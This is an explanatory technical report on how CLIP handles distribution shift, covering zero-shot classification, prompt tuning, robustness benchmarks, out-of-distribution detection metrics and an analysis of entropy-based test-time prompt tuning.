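# CLIP under distribution shift: test-time adaptation and out-of-distribution detection

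## How CLIP classifies images and what can shift

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a model that OpenAI released in 2021. It classifies an image by comparing it with short written descriptions of the possible classes, so a user can build a classifier for dog breeds or satellite photographs by typing a list of names, without collecting any labelled images. But CLIP's accuracy falls when images look unlike ordinary photographs. Test-time adaptation changes the model or its predictions during use to recover some of that accuracy, using only unlabelled test images. CLIP also assigns every image to one of the listed classes, even when the image belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag such images. Both kinds of method work with the same few quantities inside CLIP.

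### From image-text pairs to a classifier

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Most of the research uses the ViT-B/16 version, in which each vector has 512 numbers and the image encoder works on patches of 16 × 16 pixels.

Training makes the image and text vectors comparable. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the web. At each training step they took a batch of N pairs and computed the cosine similarity of every image with every text, which is the cosine of the angle between their vectors (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles). Only N of the N² combinations are real pairs. The training loss measures how poorly the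 model matches each image to its text among the N texts, and each text to its image among the N images, and averages the two. Lowering this loss pulls real pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart, which is why the method is called contrastive. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong texts. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but learning only which text goes with which image was far more efficient.

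Classification reuses this matching skill. The user writes a description for each of K classes, and the text encoder turns each description into a text feature, the vector that serves as that class's reference point. For a new image, let sᵢ be the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the text feature of class i. The probability of class i is a softmax over these similarities:

p(i) = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

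Here τ is the temperature, and sᵢ / τ is the logit of class i, its score before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. CLIP predicts the class with the highest probability. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples of the task. The text features need to be computed only once and then act as the fixed weights of a linear classifier.

Temperature controls how much a gap in similarity affects CLIP's confidence, without changing which class it predicts. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 with three class descriptions. At a temperature of 0.01, the logits are 30, 25 and 20, and the top class gets a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵ + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.993. At a temperature of 1, the logits equal the similarities, and the same class gets about 0.350, barely above the one third of a uniform guess.

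CLIP needs a small temperature because its similarities lie close together. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) observed in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* that they mostly fall between 0.1 and 0.3. With a thousand classes, an image might have a similarity of 0.3 to one class and 0.1 to all the others, which is about as clear a case as that range allows. At temperature 1, its top probability would be only 0.0012, compared with 0.0010 for a random guess. Radford and colleagues learned the temperature τ during training, starting from 0.07, and capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100 to keep training stable, so the temperature could not drop below 0.01.

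Temperature cannot change which class wins for a given image, but it can change which of two images looks more certain. For example, one image might have similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.10 to three classes, and another 0.26, 0.22 and 0.22. At temperature 0.01 their top probabilities are 0.88 and 0.96, so the second image looks more certain. At temperature 1 they are 0.357 and 0.342, so the first does. This hardly matters for classification, but it matters a good deal for detectors that accept or reject images by their top probability. Ming and colleagues set the temperature to 1 in their detector.

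### Prompts, written and learned

A class name alone is often a poor description. "Boxer" may mean a dog or an athlete, and the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, include both the bird and the machine called "crane". Single words are also rare as captions in CLIP's training data. Radford and colleagues therefore put the name into a template, such as "A photo of a {label}.", which raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. For pets, they added "a type of pet". Averaging the text features of 80 templates gained another 3.5 points on ImageNet with no extra computation per image, because each class still has only one text vector.

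Finding good wording by hand is slow, and small changes can matter more than one would like. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, report that on one dataset, Caltech101, inserting the word "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5 points. Their alternative, Context Optimization or CoOp, is the model for most later prompt tuning. CoOp replaces the words around the class name with M learned vectors:

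v₁, v₂, …, v_M, class name

Each context vector has 512 numbers, like a word embedding, but need not correspond to any word. The experiments train on 1 to 16 labelled images per class. For each image, CoOp computes the softmax probabilities as above and applies the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y), where y is the correct class. The loss is 0.007 when the correct class has probability 0.993, and about 5 when it has probability 0.0067. The gradient of the loss passes back through the text encoder and updates only the context vectors, leaving both encoders frozen. With 16 vectors shared by all classes, CoOp learns just 8,192 numbers.

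CoOp can also learn a separate context for each class, which takes about 8.2 million parameters for ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues found that this variant did better than the shared context on some specialised datasets, but mostly did worse with fewer than eight images per class. With 16 images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average over 11 datasets. The learned vectors are hard to interpret. For a dataset of pets, the nearest dictionary words included "fluffy" and "paw", but the full sequences of words made no sense.

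The learned context fits the classes in its training set. In a follow-up, *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022), the same group reported that CoOp's context transfers poorly to other classes of the same dataset. To address this, they added a small network that produces an additional context vector for each image. CoOp also has trouble with unknown classes, which Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoCoOp*, attribute to text features that drift towards the backgrounds of the training images.

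### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. For CLIP, the baseline is a little vague because its 400 million training images from the web presumably include sketches and cartoons as well as photographs. In practice, researchers use ordinary ImageNet photographs as the baseline.

Suppose a classifier's classes are beagle, boxer and pug. A clear photograph of a boxer is the ordinary case. A pencil sketch of a boxer is an example of covariate shift, because the image looks different but its class is still on the list. A good method should still answer "boxer", but this is difficult. Zhou and colleagues measured 67% accuracy for zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet photographs and 46% on sketches of the same classes.

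A photograph of a dalmatian is a case of semantic shift, because its class is missing from the list. The softmax still divides a total probability of 1 among beagle, boxer and pug, even though none of them is right. Ming and colleagues define unknown classes by the user's list, not by the training data, so the dalmatian is unknown even if the photograph is sharp and well lit and CLIP trained on thousands of captioned dalmatians. If the user adds "dalmatian" to the list, the same photograph becomes an image of a known class.

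Now suppose the classifier runs at a boxer show and receives a thousand photographs of boxers in a row. This is label shift, in which the classes stay the same and each photograph is ordinary, but the proportions of the classes or the order in which they arrive changes. A single image would not reveal the shift. Episodic adaptation starts afresh for each image, so the order of the images does not affect its predictions. Online adaptation carries information forward from earlier images, so a long run of boxers can make its predictions better or worse.

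Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, create such streams artificially. They divide the test stream into time slots and spread each class's images over the slots at random, with one parameter that controls how tightly a class clusters. In the extreme setting, all images of one class arrive before the next class begins. This changes the order of the images but not the total number in each class.

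The shifts can also occur together, as in a sketch of a dalmatian when dalmatian is not one of the known classes. A method that assigns every unusual-looking image to a known class will misclassify this sketch. Rejecting all such images as unknown avoids that error but also rejects sketches of known classes, such as boxer.

Papers use "out-of-distribution" in two senses, which can cause this confusion. Huang and colleagues use it for sketches and other altered images of known classes, as is common in work on adaptation. In work on detection, including that of Miyai and colleagues, it means images of unknown classes. This report uses "out-of-distribution" (OOD) only in the second sense from here on, and calls any image whose class is on the list "in-distribution" (ID). The sketched boxer is therefore ID, and the ordinary photograph of a dalmatian is OOD because its class is not on the list.

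### Measuring confidence and error

Adaptation methods have no labels to learn from, and many of them use entropy as a substitute. Entropy measures how spread out a predicted distribution is:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) log p(i)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the three-class example above has an entropy of 0.041 at temperature 0.01 and 1.098 at temperature 1, just short of the maximum of 1.099. A prediction with low entropy is confident but not necessarily correct.

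Detection research relies mainly on two measures. Both assume a detector that gives each image a score, with higher scores meaning "more likely known". FPR95 is the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID images pass, so lower is better. For example, with 20 ID images and 10 OOD images, the threshold is set so that 19 of the ID images pass. If 4 of the OOD images also pass, FPR95 is 40%.

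AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. For example, if three ID images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two OOD images score 0.6 and 0.3, the ID image scores higher in five of the six ID–OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

The two measures can disagree because FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID images, while AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD images. Miyai and colleagues tested two training-free detectors with nearly equal average AUROC (90.76% and 90.83%) but different average FPR95 (42.82% and 35.47%). This difference matters when choosing a threshold.

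Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The usual procedure groups predictions by similar confidence, measures the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and makes 40 at 60% confidence and gets 22 right (55%). The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. A method that raises accuracy can still worsen ECE, for example by pushing every prediction towards certainty.

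### The standard test sets

Most published results use the same few image datasets. The counts below are the ones Zhou and colleagues report for their test splits, except for the ImageNet-C counts, which come from Huang and colleagues' description.

| Test set | Contents | Classes; test images | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 1,000; 50,000 | Baseline |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, gathered by ImageNet's procedure | 1,000; 10,000 | Covariate shift |
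| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 1,000; 50,889 | Covariate shift |
| ImageNet-A | Real photographs selected because ImageNet classifiers fail on them | 200; 7,500 | Covariate shift |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | 200; 30,000 | Covariate shift |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet test images with noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion | 1,000; 50,000 images under 15 corruptions at 5 severities | Covariate shift |
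| Caltech101 | General objects | 100; 2,465 | Fine-grained group |
| OxfordPets | Cat and dog breeds | 37; 3,669 | Fine-grained group |
| StanfordCars | Car models | 196; 8,041 | Fine-grained group |
| Flowers102 | Flower species | 102; 2,463 | Fine-grained group |
| Food101 | Dishes | 101; 30,300 | Fine-grained group |
| FGVC Aircraft | Aircraft variants | 100; 3,333 | Fine-grained group |
| SUN397 | Indoor and outdoor scenes | 397; 19,850 | Fine-grained group |
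| DTD | Textures | 47; 1,692 | Fine-grained group |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images of land use | 10; 8,100 | Fine-grained group |
| UCF101 | Human actions, one frame per video | 101; 3,783 | Fine-grained group |
| iNaturalist | Plant and animal species | No class shared with the ID list | OOD images |
| SUN | Scenes | No class shared with the ID list | OOD images |
| Places | Scenes | No class shared with the ID list | OOD images |
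| Texture | Textures | No class shared with the ID list | OOD images |

The label "fine-grained" is loose. It fits a dataset of car models, but EuroSAT has only ten broad land types and is difficult because its images are taken from above. Each dataset in this group has its own list of classes, so a result on it reflects how well CLIP classifies a specialised subject as much as how well it handles unusual images.

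DTD and SUN397 come from the same collections as the Texture and SUN sets in the last rows. A picture of a striped surface can therefore be an ID image in one experiment and an OOD image in another, depending only on the list of classes. The four OOD sets also look quite different from most ImageNet objects, and a detector that rejects a meadow may still accept a wolf as a dog. Ming and colleagues therefore built a harder test with closely related ID and OOD classes.

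## How well CLIP holds up before any adaptation

Without any adaptation, CLIP handles natural covariate shifts, such as sketches, paintings or photographs that someone else collected, much better than earlier image classifiers did. It does badly on synthetic shifts, where a program has added noise or blur to the image, and is no better than the earlier classifiers there.

### The claim of 2021

Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with classifiers trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They reported that CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on naturally shifted test sets by up to 75%. One comparison used a ResNet-101, a standard image network, that matched CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that the ResNet-101 became less accurate as the test images grew less like ImageNet's, while CLIP stayed fairly accurate.

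It is important to match the models' accuracy because better classifiers usually do better on shifted images too. A model that gains three points on ImageNet will probably also gain some on ImageNet-V2, without having become any more robust. Taori and colleagues proposed a measure that separates the two effects, called effective robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, use it to study CLIP. They take many models trained on ImageNet and fit a curve β that predicts a model's accuracy under shift from its accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a new model f is its height above that curve:

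ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f))

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose about 6. If an ordinary model and a CLIP model both scored 75% on ImageNet, they would get roughly 63% and 69% on ImageNet-V2. The CLIP model's effective robustness, which is its advantage over an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be 6 points. An ordinary model that scored 80% on ImageNet and 68% on ImageNet-V2 would have an effective robustness of zero, even though it beats the first ordinary model on both sets. According to *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), zero-shot CLIP was the first method to achieve substantial effective robustness consistently across the natural shifts.

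### Where the robustness comes from

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. It trained on far more images, drawn from more varied sources. It learned from text instead of class labels, with a contrastive loss, and it used written prompts at test time. CLIP may also have already seen the test images, or similar ones, during training, which would make its results less impressive.

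The 400 million training images may explain why CLIP is accurate, but their number alone does not seem to explain why it sits above the curve. Fang and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which training on smaller random subsets of a dataset lowered accuracy but left models on the same curve. This argument covers only random subsets, which keep the mixture of images the same. A web collection may well pick up new kinds of image as it grows.

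To test whether language makes models robust, Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions, a dataset of ImageNet images with both text and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images. The text contains the name of the image's class in 94% of cases. They trained a small CLIP model on the images and text, and trained the same image encoder as an ordinary classifier on the images and labels. The CLIP model roughly followed the same trend as ordinary ImageNet models, when it should have risen above that trend if language made models robust.

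One weakness of this experiment is that its models were far less accurate than CLIP. Even the best choice of caption gave only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches. A second experiment used the much larger YFCC-15M collection of Flickr images. Fang and colleagues first trained an encoder on the images alone. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, used the matches as labels, and discarded the text. This procedure uses no language model, yet it matched the accuracy of CLIP training. Across their experiments, only changing the training images produced large gains in effective robustness, while the contrastive loss and test-time prompts contributed little or nothing.

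On this account, the variety of CLIP's training images produces its robustness, and language helps indirectly by letting developers train on images from the web without agreeing on a list of classes and labeling every image. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports this. Its CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets. Models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on web-scale data, were the most robust for every type of encoder.

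Varied training data does not guarantee a robust classifier, however, because fitting CLIP to one kind of image can remove some of its robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* found that training the OpenCLIP models further on ImageNet reduced their effective robustness, although it remained significant. Radford and colleagues left the encoders unchanged and fitted a classifier to CLIP's image features using 16 labelled photographs per class. This classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust.

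### Had CLIP already seen the test images?

Radford and colleagues checked CLIP's training data for copies of test images by running a duplicate detector on 35 datasets. For each dataset, they compared accuracy on all the images with accuracy on only those without a close match in the training data. The median overlap was 2.2%. The two accuracies differed by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets. Including the matched images raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap.

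The check for duplicates has limits. The detector may have missed copies, since nobody could verify its results across 400 million images. The duplicates in a dataset can also be harder or easier to classify than the rest. In one video dataset, many of the "duplicates" were black frames between scenes, and CLIP's accuracy on them was about 20 points lower. And as *Multimodal Deep Learning* points out, OpenAI has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot verify the analysis.

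ObjectNet, one of the test sets, avoids most of this problem. It shows everyday objects against random backgrounds and from odd angles. Its images are newer than CLIP's training data, so CLIP cannot have trained on copies of them, yet CLIP is highly robust on this test set too.

But a model could benefit from similar images without seeing any copies. If the training data held thousands of sketches of boxers, recognising a new one would require little generalisation. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are, then trained CLIP models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and remained far better under shift than ImageNet models with equal accuracy on ImageNet, which suggests that CLIP's robustness doesn't come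 mainly from similarity.

This result shows that high similarity between training and test images is not the whole explanation for CLIP's robustness. It does not show that CLIP can handle a style absent from its training data, because removing the closest matches to a test sketch may leave many other sketches in that data. The result is therefore compatible with Fang and colleagues' account, which attributes the robustness to broad coverage of styles in the training data.

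CLIP's results on handwritten digits suggest that it does poorly on images unlike those in its training data. Radford and colleagues found almost no images in that data resembling the digits of MNIST, a classic test set. Zero-shot CLIP scored 88% on MNIST, worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels. In Radford and colleagues' view, CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation and instead avoids it by training on so much data that most test images are no longer unusual.

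### Current baselines

Huang and colleagues (2026) remeasured zero-shot CLIP as a baseline for comparing adaptation methods. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, did the same for SigLIP, a later model with the same two-encoder design but a sigmoid loss in place of CLIP's softmax loss. The sigmoid loss classifies each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch. Both groups used the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and their results for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP agree to within 0.03 points, so their figures seem comparable.

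| Test set (accuracy, %) | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 58.15 | 66.72 | 75.69 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 51.51 | 60.86 | 68.43 |
| ImageNet-A | 21.84 | 47.87 | 45.05 |
| ImageNet-R | 56.12 | 73.98 | 89.30 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33.35 | 46.08 | 66.57 |
| Average of the four shifted sets | 40.71 | 57.20 | 67.34 |
| ImageNet-C, average of 15 corruptions | 11.26 | 25.51 | not tested |

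CLIP ViT-B/16 appears to do better on paintings and cartoons (ImageNet-R) than on photographs, but ImageNet-R, like ImageNet-A, has only 200 classes to choose from. ImageNet-A's photographs were selected using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which puts ImageNet models at a disadvantage. Fang and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out of some of their plots because this filtering distorts the curve. ImageNet-Sketch keeps all 1,000 classes, so it shows the effect of a change of style more clearly. CLIP ViT-B/16 loses 20.6 points on it.

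SigLIP loses only 9.1 points on sketches, but it scores slightly below CLIP on ImageNet-A. Google also trained SigLIP on different web data, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from the new loss. Given Fang and colleagues' results, the data seems the more likely cause. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP adds about ten points to the average over the four shifted sets, more than any adaptation method added to CLIP in Huang and colleagues' tests.

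On the ten datasets with their own lists of classes, CLIP ViT-B/16 averages 63.76% accuracy and SigLIP 73.89%. CLIP's accuracy ranges from 93.31% on the general objects of Caltech101 to 23.76% on aircraft variants, and is 42.02% on EuroSAT's satellite images. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP struggles to count objects, and that its accuracy can be close to random on tasks that web captions rarely cover, such as judging the distance to the nearest car in a photo.

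### Why corruption does more damage than a change of style

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP had the best effective robustness on all seven natural shifts tested, but was no more robust than the corresponding ImageNet models on ImageNet-C.

CLIP's average accuracy drops to 25.51% partly because Huang and colleagues used only the strongest of ImageNet-C's five severity levels. Sketches have no severity setting, so the finding that corruption hurts more than style partly reflects how strong ImageNet-C's makers made the corruption at that level. Accuracy also varies widely by type of corruption. CLIP scores 55.61% with changed brightness, 37.60% with fog, 33.70% with JPEG compression, 13.43% with elastic distortion and 13.25% with Gaussian noise. At this severity, CLIP handles brighter photographs better than sketches, but noisy photographs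 far worse.

One possible explanation is the variety of the training data. People post sketches and cartoons on the web and describe what they show, so CLIP can learn that a few pencil lines and a photograph can both show a boxer. People presumably post far fewer very noisy pictures. This explanation fits the result on handwritten digits, but none of the experiments above tested it for noise or blur.

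*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) measured how corruption affects two kinds of spread in CLIP's image vectors. Between-class variance is the average squared distance from each class's mean vector to the overall mean. Within-class variance is the average squared distance from each image's vector to the mean of its class. Classification is easier when the first is large and the second is small. As corruption became more severe, both shrank, so the vectors of all images became more alike, whatever their class.

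Accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with between-class variance and 0.86 with within-class variance across 76 versions of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs. The versions were the clean images and 15 corruptions, each at five severities.

A simplified model shows how both could shrink together. Bao and colleagues assume two equally common classes and split each image's features into four parts: a class signal μ that points one way for one class and the opposite way for the other; irrelevant detail of total size d, such as the background; a shift δ that the corruption adds to every image alike; and random noise of size n. The last two grow with the severity s. CLIP scales every image vector to length 1, so the parts compete for a fixed total. With many images, the variances approach

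between-class = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + d + s²‖δ‖² + s²n)

within-class = (d + s²n) / (‖μ‖² + d + s²‖δ‖² + s²n)

Suppose ‖μ‖² = 4, d = 4, ‖δ‖² = 6 and n = 2. On clean images (s = 0), the between-class and within-class variances are both 0.5. They fall to 0.25 and 0.375 at s = 1, and to 0.10 and 0.30 at s = 2. The remaining 0.60 at s = 2 comes from the shift that all the images share, which carries no information about their class. The class signal has not shrunk, but it now makes up a tenth of the total instead of half.

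Without the shared shift, the formula would make within-class variance rise with the severity of the corruption, but Bao and colleagues measured a fall. Still, the model is much simpler than CLIP's encoder, and a correlation of 0.98 does not establish a cause. An encoder that could no longer recognise the objects would also produce class means that lie close together. Bao and colleagues got somewhat stronger evidence by adjusting the encoder's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal features, to increase the estimated between-class variance. This improved accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that methods which retune these layers do best on corrupted images but rank low on natural shifts. They argue that noise and blur change low-level image statistics, which normalisation layers can partly correct, while a sketch changes something more abstract.

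Another hypothesis is that language supervision makes CLIP less robust to image corruption. Captions mention dogs and beaches, not edges or grain, so training on them might teach the encoder to discard low-level visual structure that would help it recognise a damaged image. Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, argue that CLIP then maps the distorted image to the nearest class description, often a wrong one, with high confidence. They rely on earlier analyses by others for the claim about lost structure, and their own evidence is indirect. Combining CLIP with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, reduced the calibration error of a CLIP model undergoing adaptation from 40% to 21% on corrupted images.

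That improvement does not show that language is the cause, since averaging two different models often makes predictions less overconfident. ImageNet models, which are trained without captions, also do badly on ImageNet-C, and CLIP seems to be no more robust than they are. This does not settle the question either, because class labels, like captions, leave out edges and grain. A better test would train encoders on the same images with captions, with labels and with neither, and then compare them on corrupted images. Fang and colleagues' dataset would allow this, but they used it only for natural shifts. There is good evidence that the image vectors shrink, but the role of language is still a plausible guess.

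### A different kind of "out-of-distribution" in large vision-language models

Many newer systems attach an image encoder to a large language model and answer questions about a picture in words. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini, on out-of-distribution data, but it uses the term differently from both senses described earlier. The objects belong to common categories such as people and vehicles, but they are either incidental to the scene, as a small chair at the edge of a street scene might be, or unusual in form. In this report's terms, they are difficult examples of known classes.

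Lin and colleagues took images from collections of everyday and driving scenes. They used CLIP and BLIP-2, another model that matches images with text, to score how well each image matched category names. They flagged an object if its score was very low or if a wrong category scored higher. Objects flagged by one model formed an easier group, and objects flagged by both formed a harder one. People also did some checking. The tested systems then had to say whether the image contained the object and also answer the negated question, so guessing would score 50%.

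GPT-4o scored 91.95% on ordinary objects, 73.37% on the easier group and 65.13% on the harder one. Gemini's score fell from 91.12% on ordinary objects to 63.54% on the harder group, and the score of InternVL2.5, an open model, fell from 91.66% to 58.49%. Several models' errors were mostly overlooked objects. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, answered "yes" in only 41% of the harder cases where that was correct. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the harder group to 73.45%, but it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary objects to 78.13%. Current models may do better than these older ones.

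Some of the drop also comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the objects. They selected objects that were difficult for CLIP and BLIP-2, and several of the tested systems use CLIP or a similar model as their image encoder. When they repeated the selection with two other scoring models, the accuracy of four tested systems changed by at most 2.2 points, so the result does not depend on CLIP in particular. But the two replacements also learned by matching images with text, and they may well miss the same objects.

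## Adapting by gradient steps on unlabelled test images

CoOp's loss requires labelled images. Most methods that take gradient steps on unlabelled test images minimise entropy instead, changing some of CLIP's parameters to make its predictions more confident. This helps when CLIP ranks the right class first with low confidence, but makes the error worse when it ranks a wrong class first.

### Test-time prompt tuning

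Shu and colleagues introduced test-time prompt tuning, or TPT, in 2022, and many later methods copy its recipe. TPT starts from the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name. As in CoOp, the four words before the name become context vectors, which hold 2,048 numbers in total. For each test image, TPT goes through these steps:

1. Make 63 altered copies of the image, mainly by random cropping and flipping. With the original, this gives 64 views.
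2. Classify every view and compute the entropy of each prediction.
3. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, which is about six.
4. Average the predictions of these views.
5. Take one gradient step on the context vectors to lower the entropy of the average.
6. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then restore the old prompt.

A random crop of a boxer on a lawn may contain only grass. CLIP is often unsure about such views, so step 3 should discard them. TPT averages the predictions before it computes the entropy because CLIP can make confident but conflicting predictions for different views. If CLIP is certain that one view shows a boxer and another shows a pug, each prediction has an entropy of zero, but their average is split evenly and has an entropy of 0.69. Restoring the prompt makes TPT episodic, so a mistake on one image cannot affect the next.

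### What the gradient does to the scores

Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, work out how step 5 pushes on each view's logits. Let p_jc be the probability that view j gives to class c, and let a_c be the average of these probabilities over the N views that TPT keeps. The loss is the entropy of the average:

L = −Σ_c a_c log a_c

Raising a_c slightly changes the loss at a rate of −(log a_c + 1). Raising view j's logit for class c increases p_jc at a rate of p_jc(1 − p_jc) and lowers the probability of every other class c′ at a rate of p_jc p_jc′. Each of these changes reaches the average divided by N. The chain rule combines the two effects, and the constant 1 drops out because the changes in probability add up to zero. A gradient step moves against the gradient, so the push on the logit is

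−∂L/∂z_jc = (1/N) Σ_c′ p_jc p_jc′ log(a_c / a_c′)

Each term compares class c with one other class. The logarithm is positive if the average probability of c is higher than that of the other class, and negative if it is lower. The factor p_jc p_jc′ is large only if both classes have substantial probability for that view.

Suppose there are two classes and two views, with predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). The average is (0.6, 0.4), and log(0.6/0.4) is 0.405. The upward push on the class 1 logit is ½ × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.405, or about 0.018, for the first view and ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.405, or about 0.043, for the second. In each view, the class 2 logit gets an equal downward push. The second view's prediction favours class 2 but moves towards class 1, and it gets the larger push because its probabilities are closer to even.

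The calculation doesn't use the true class, so if the image shows class 2, the step pulls the only correct view towards the wrong answer. With any number of classes, the step never pushes down any view's logit for the class that leads the average, because none of the logarithms for that class is negative. A smaller lead weakens the push but doesn't change its direction. An average of (0.51, 0.49) would still push both views towards class 1, about a tenth as strongly. A completely certain view gets no push, so the most confident views, which TPT keeps, are the ones that contribute least to the update.

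Sukumar and Thayasiyam prove that lowering the entropy of the average does not necessarily bring the views into agreement. With three classes, take the views (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), whose average is (0.45, 0.325, 0.225). In the second view, the push on class 1 is 0.022 and the push on class 2 is 0.029. Class 1 has the highest average probability, but this view gets a slightly stronger push towards class 2, because most of its probability is split between classes 2 and 3, and the average gives class 2 a higher probability than class 3.

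These numbers describe the force on the logits, which may move differently. TPT cannot change the logits one at a time, since all views and classes share the same four context vectors. When Sukumar and Thayasiyam compared the force with the actual movement, the signs matched 61.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The optimiser adds further distortion. They use AdamW, restarted for every image, and its first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient entry. An image for which CLIP's prediction is nearly certain therefore changes the prompt as much as one for which it is uncertain.

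### How much the gradient step contributes

Sukumar and Thayasiyam also measured the effect of each stage of the pipeline on ImageNet-A while holding the others fixed. Selecting views accounted for 18.94 percentage points of accuracy, the averaging method for 2.13, and the gradient step for −0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. This agrees with the case for ZERO, a method that omits the gradient step. ZERO's developers had proved that the step largely leaves the top class in the averaged prediction unchanged.

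The gradient step does improve TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A. Huang and colleagues ran TPT on this dataset with several learning rates, which set the size of the step. Accuracy was 48.09% at the smallest rate, almost the same as CLIP's 47.87% without adaptation, and 52.03% at the default rate. TPT classifies the original image with the new prompt, so the other views can influence the answer only through the gradient step, which does preserve some of their information. The audit instead takes the average over the selected views as its answer. This seems to preserve more of their information, since the audit's version scored 59.6% on a sample of 2,000 images.

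Larger or repeated steps close part of this gap. Accuracy peaked at 52.71% with a learning rate of 0.01 but fell to 47.44% at 0.05, slightly below unadapted CLIP. Taking 20 steps per image raised it to 56.11% but took 15 times as long. Creating the views with plain crops and flips instead of AugMix, the more elaborate set of distortions that TPT normally uses, raised TPT's accuracy from 52.03% to 53.77% and required less computation than the extra steps.

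Sukumar and Thayasiyam test how well entropy selects views. They focus on errors that a better choice of views could fix, where the averaged prediction is wrong but at least one of the 64 views gives the right answer. These make up 49 to 73% of all errors. For each such image, they compute the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct view has lower entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect one. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the AUROC was 0.788 over all images but 0.503 on the fixable errors, almost exactly chance.

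Confident views often agree with each other, so picking images where the average is wrong may simply pick images where the confident views are wrong. To check whether this explained the result, they split each image's views into two random halves, used one half to decide whether the error was fixable, and computed the AUROC on the other. The AUROC barely changed.

On the fixable errors, selecting views by entropy still did slightly better than selecting them at random, with 20.15% accuracy against 17.17%. A selector that knew the labels reached 84.03%, so entropy achieved about a twentieth of the possible improvement over random selection. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that entropy has a correlation of −0.93 with accuracy across batches, because low entropy is a good sign that an image is easy but is little help in choosing which view of a hard image to trust.

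Part of the reason is that entropy ignores which class each probability belongs to. A view that is 90% sure of "boxer" and one that is 90% sure of "pug" have the same entropy if the remaining probability is spread in the same way. Sukumar and Thayasiyam trained two models to pick good views from the same probabilities, one with the values sorted by size and the other with each value attached to its class. The model that kept the classes did 8.6 points better on average. Both models learned from labels, so the comparison measures how much information sorting destroys but doesn't provide a usable method.

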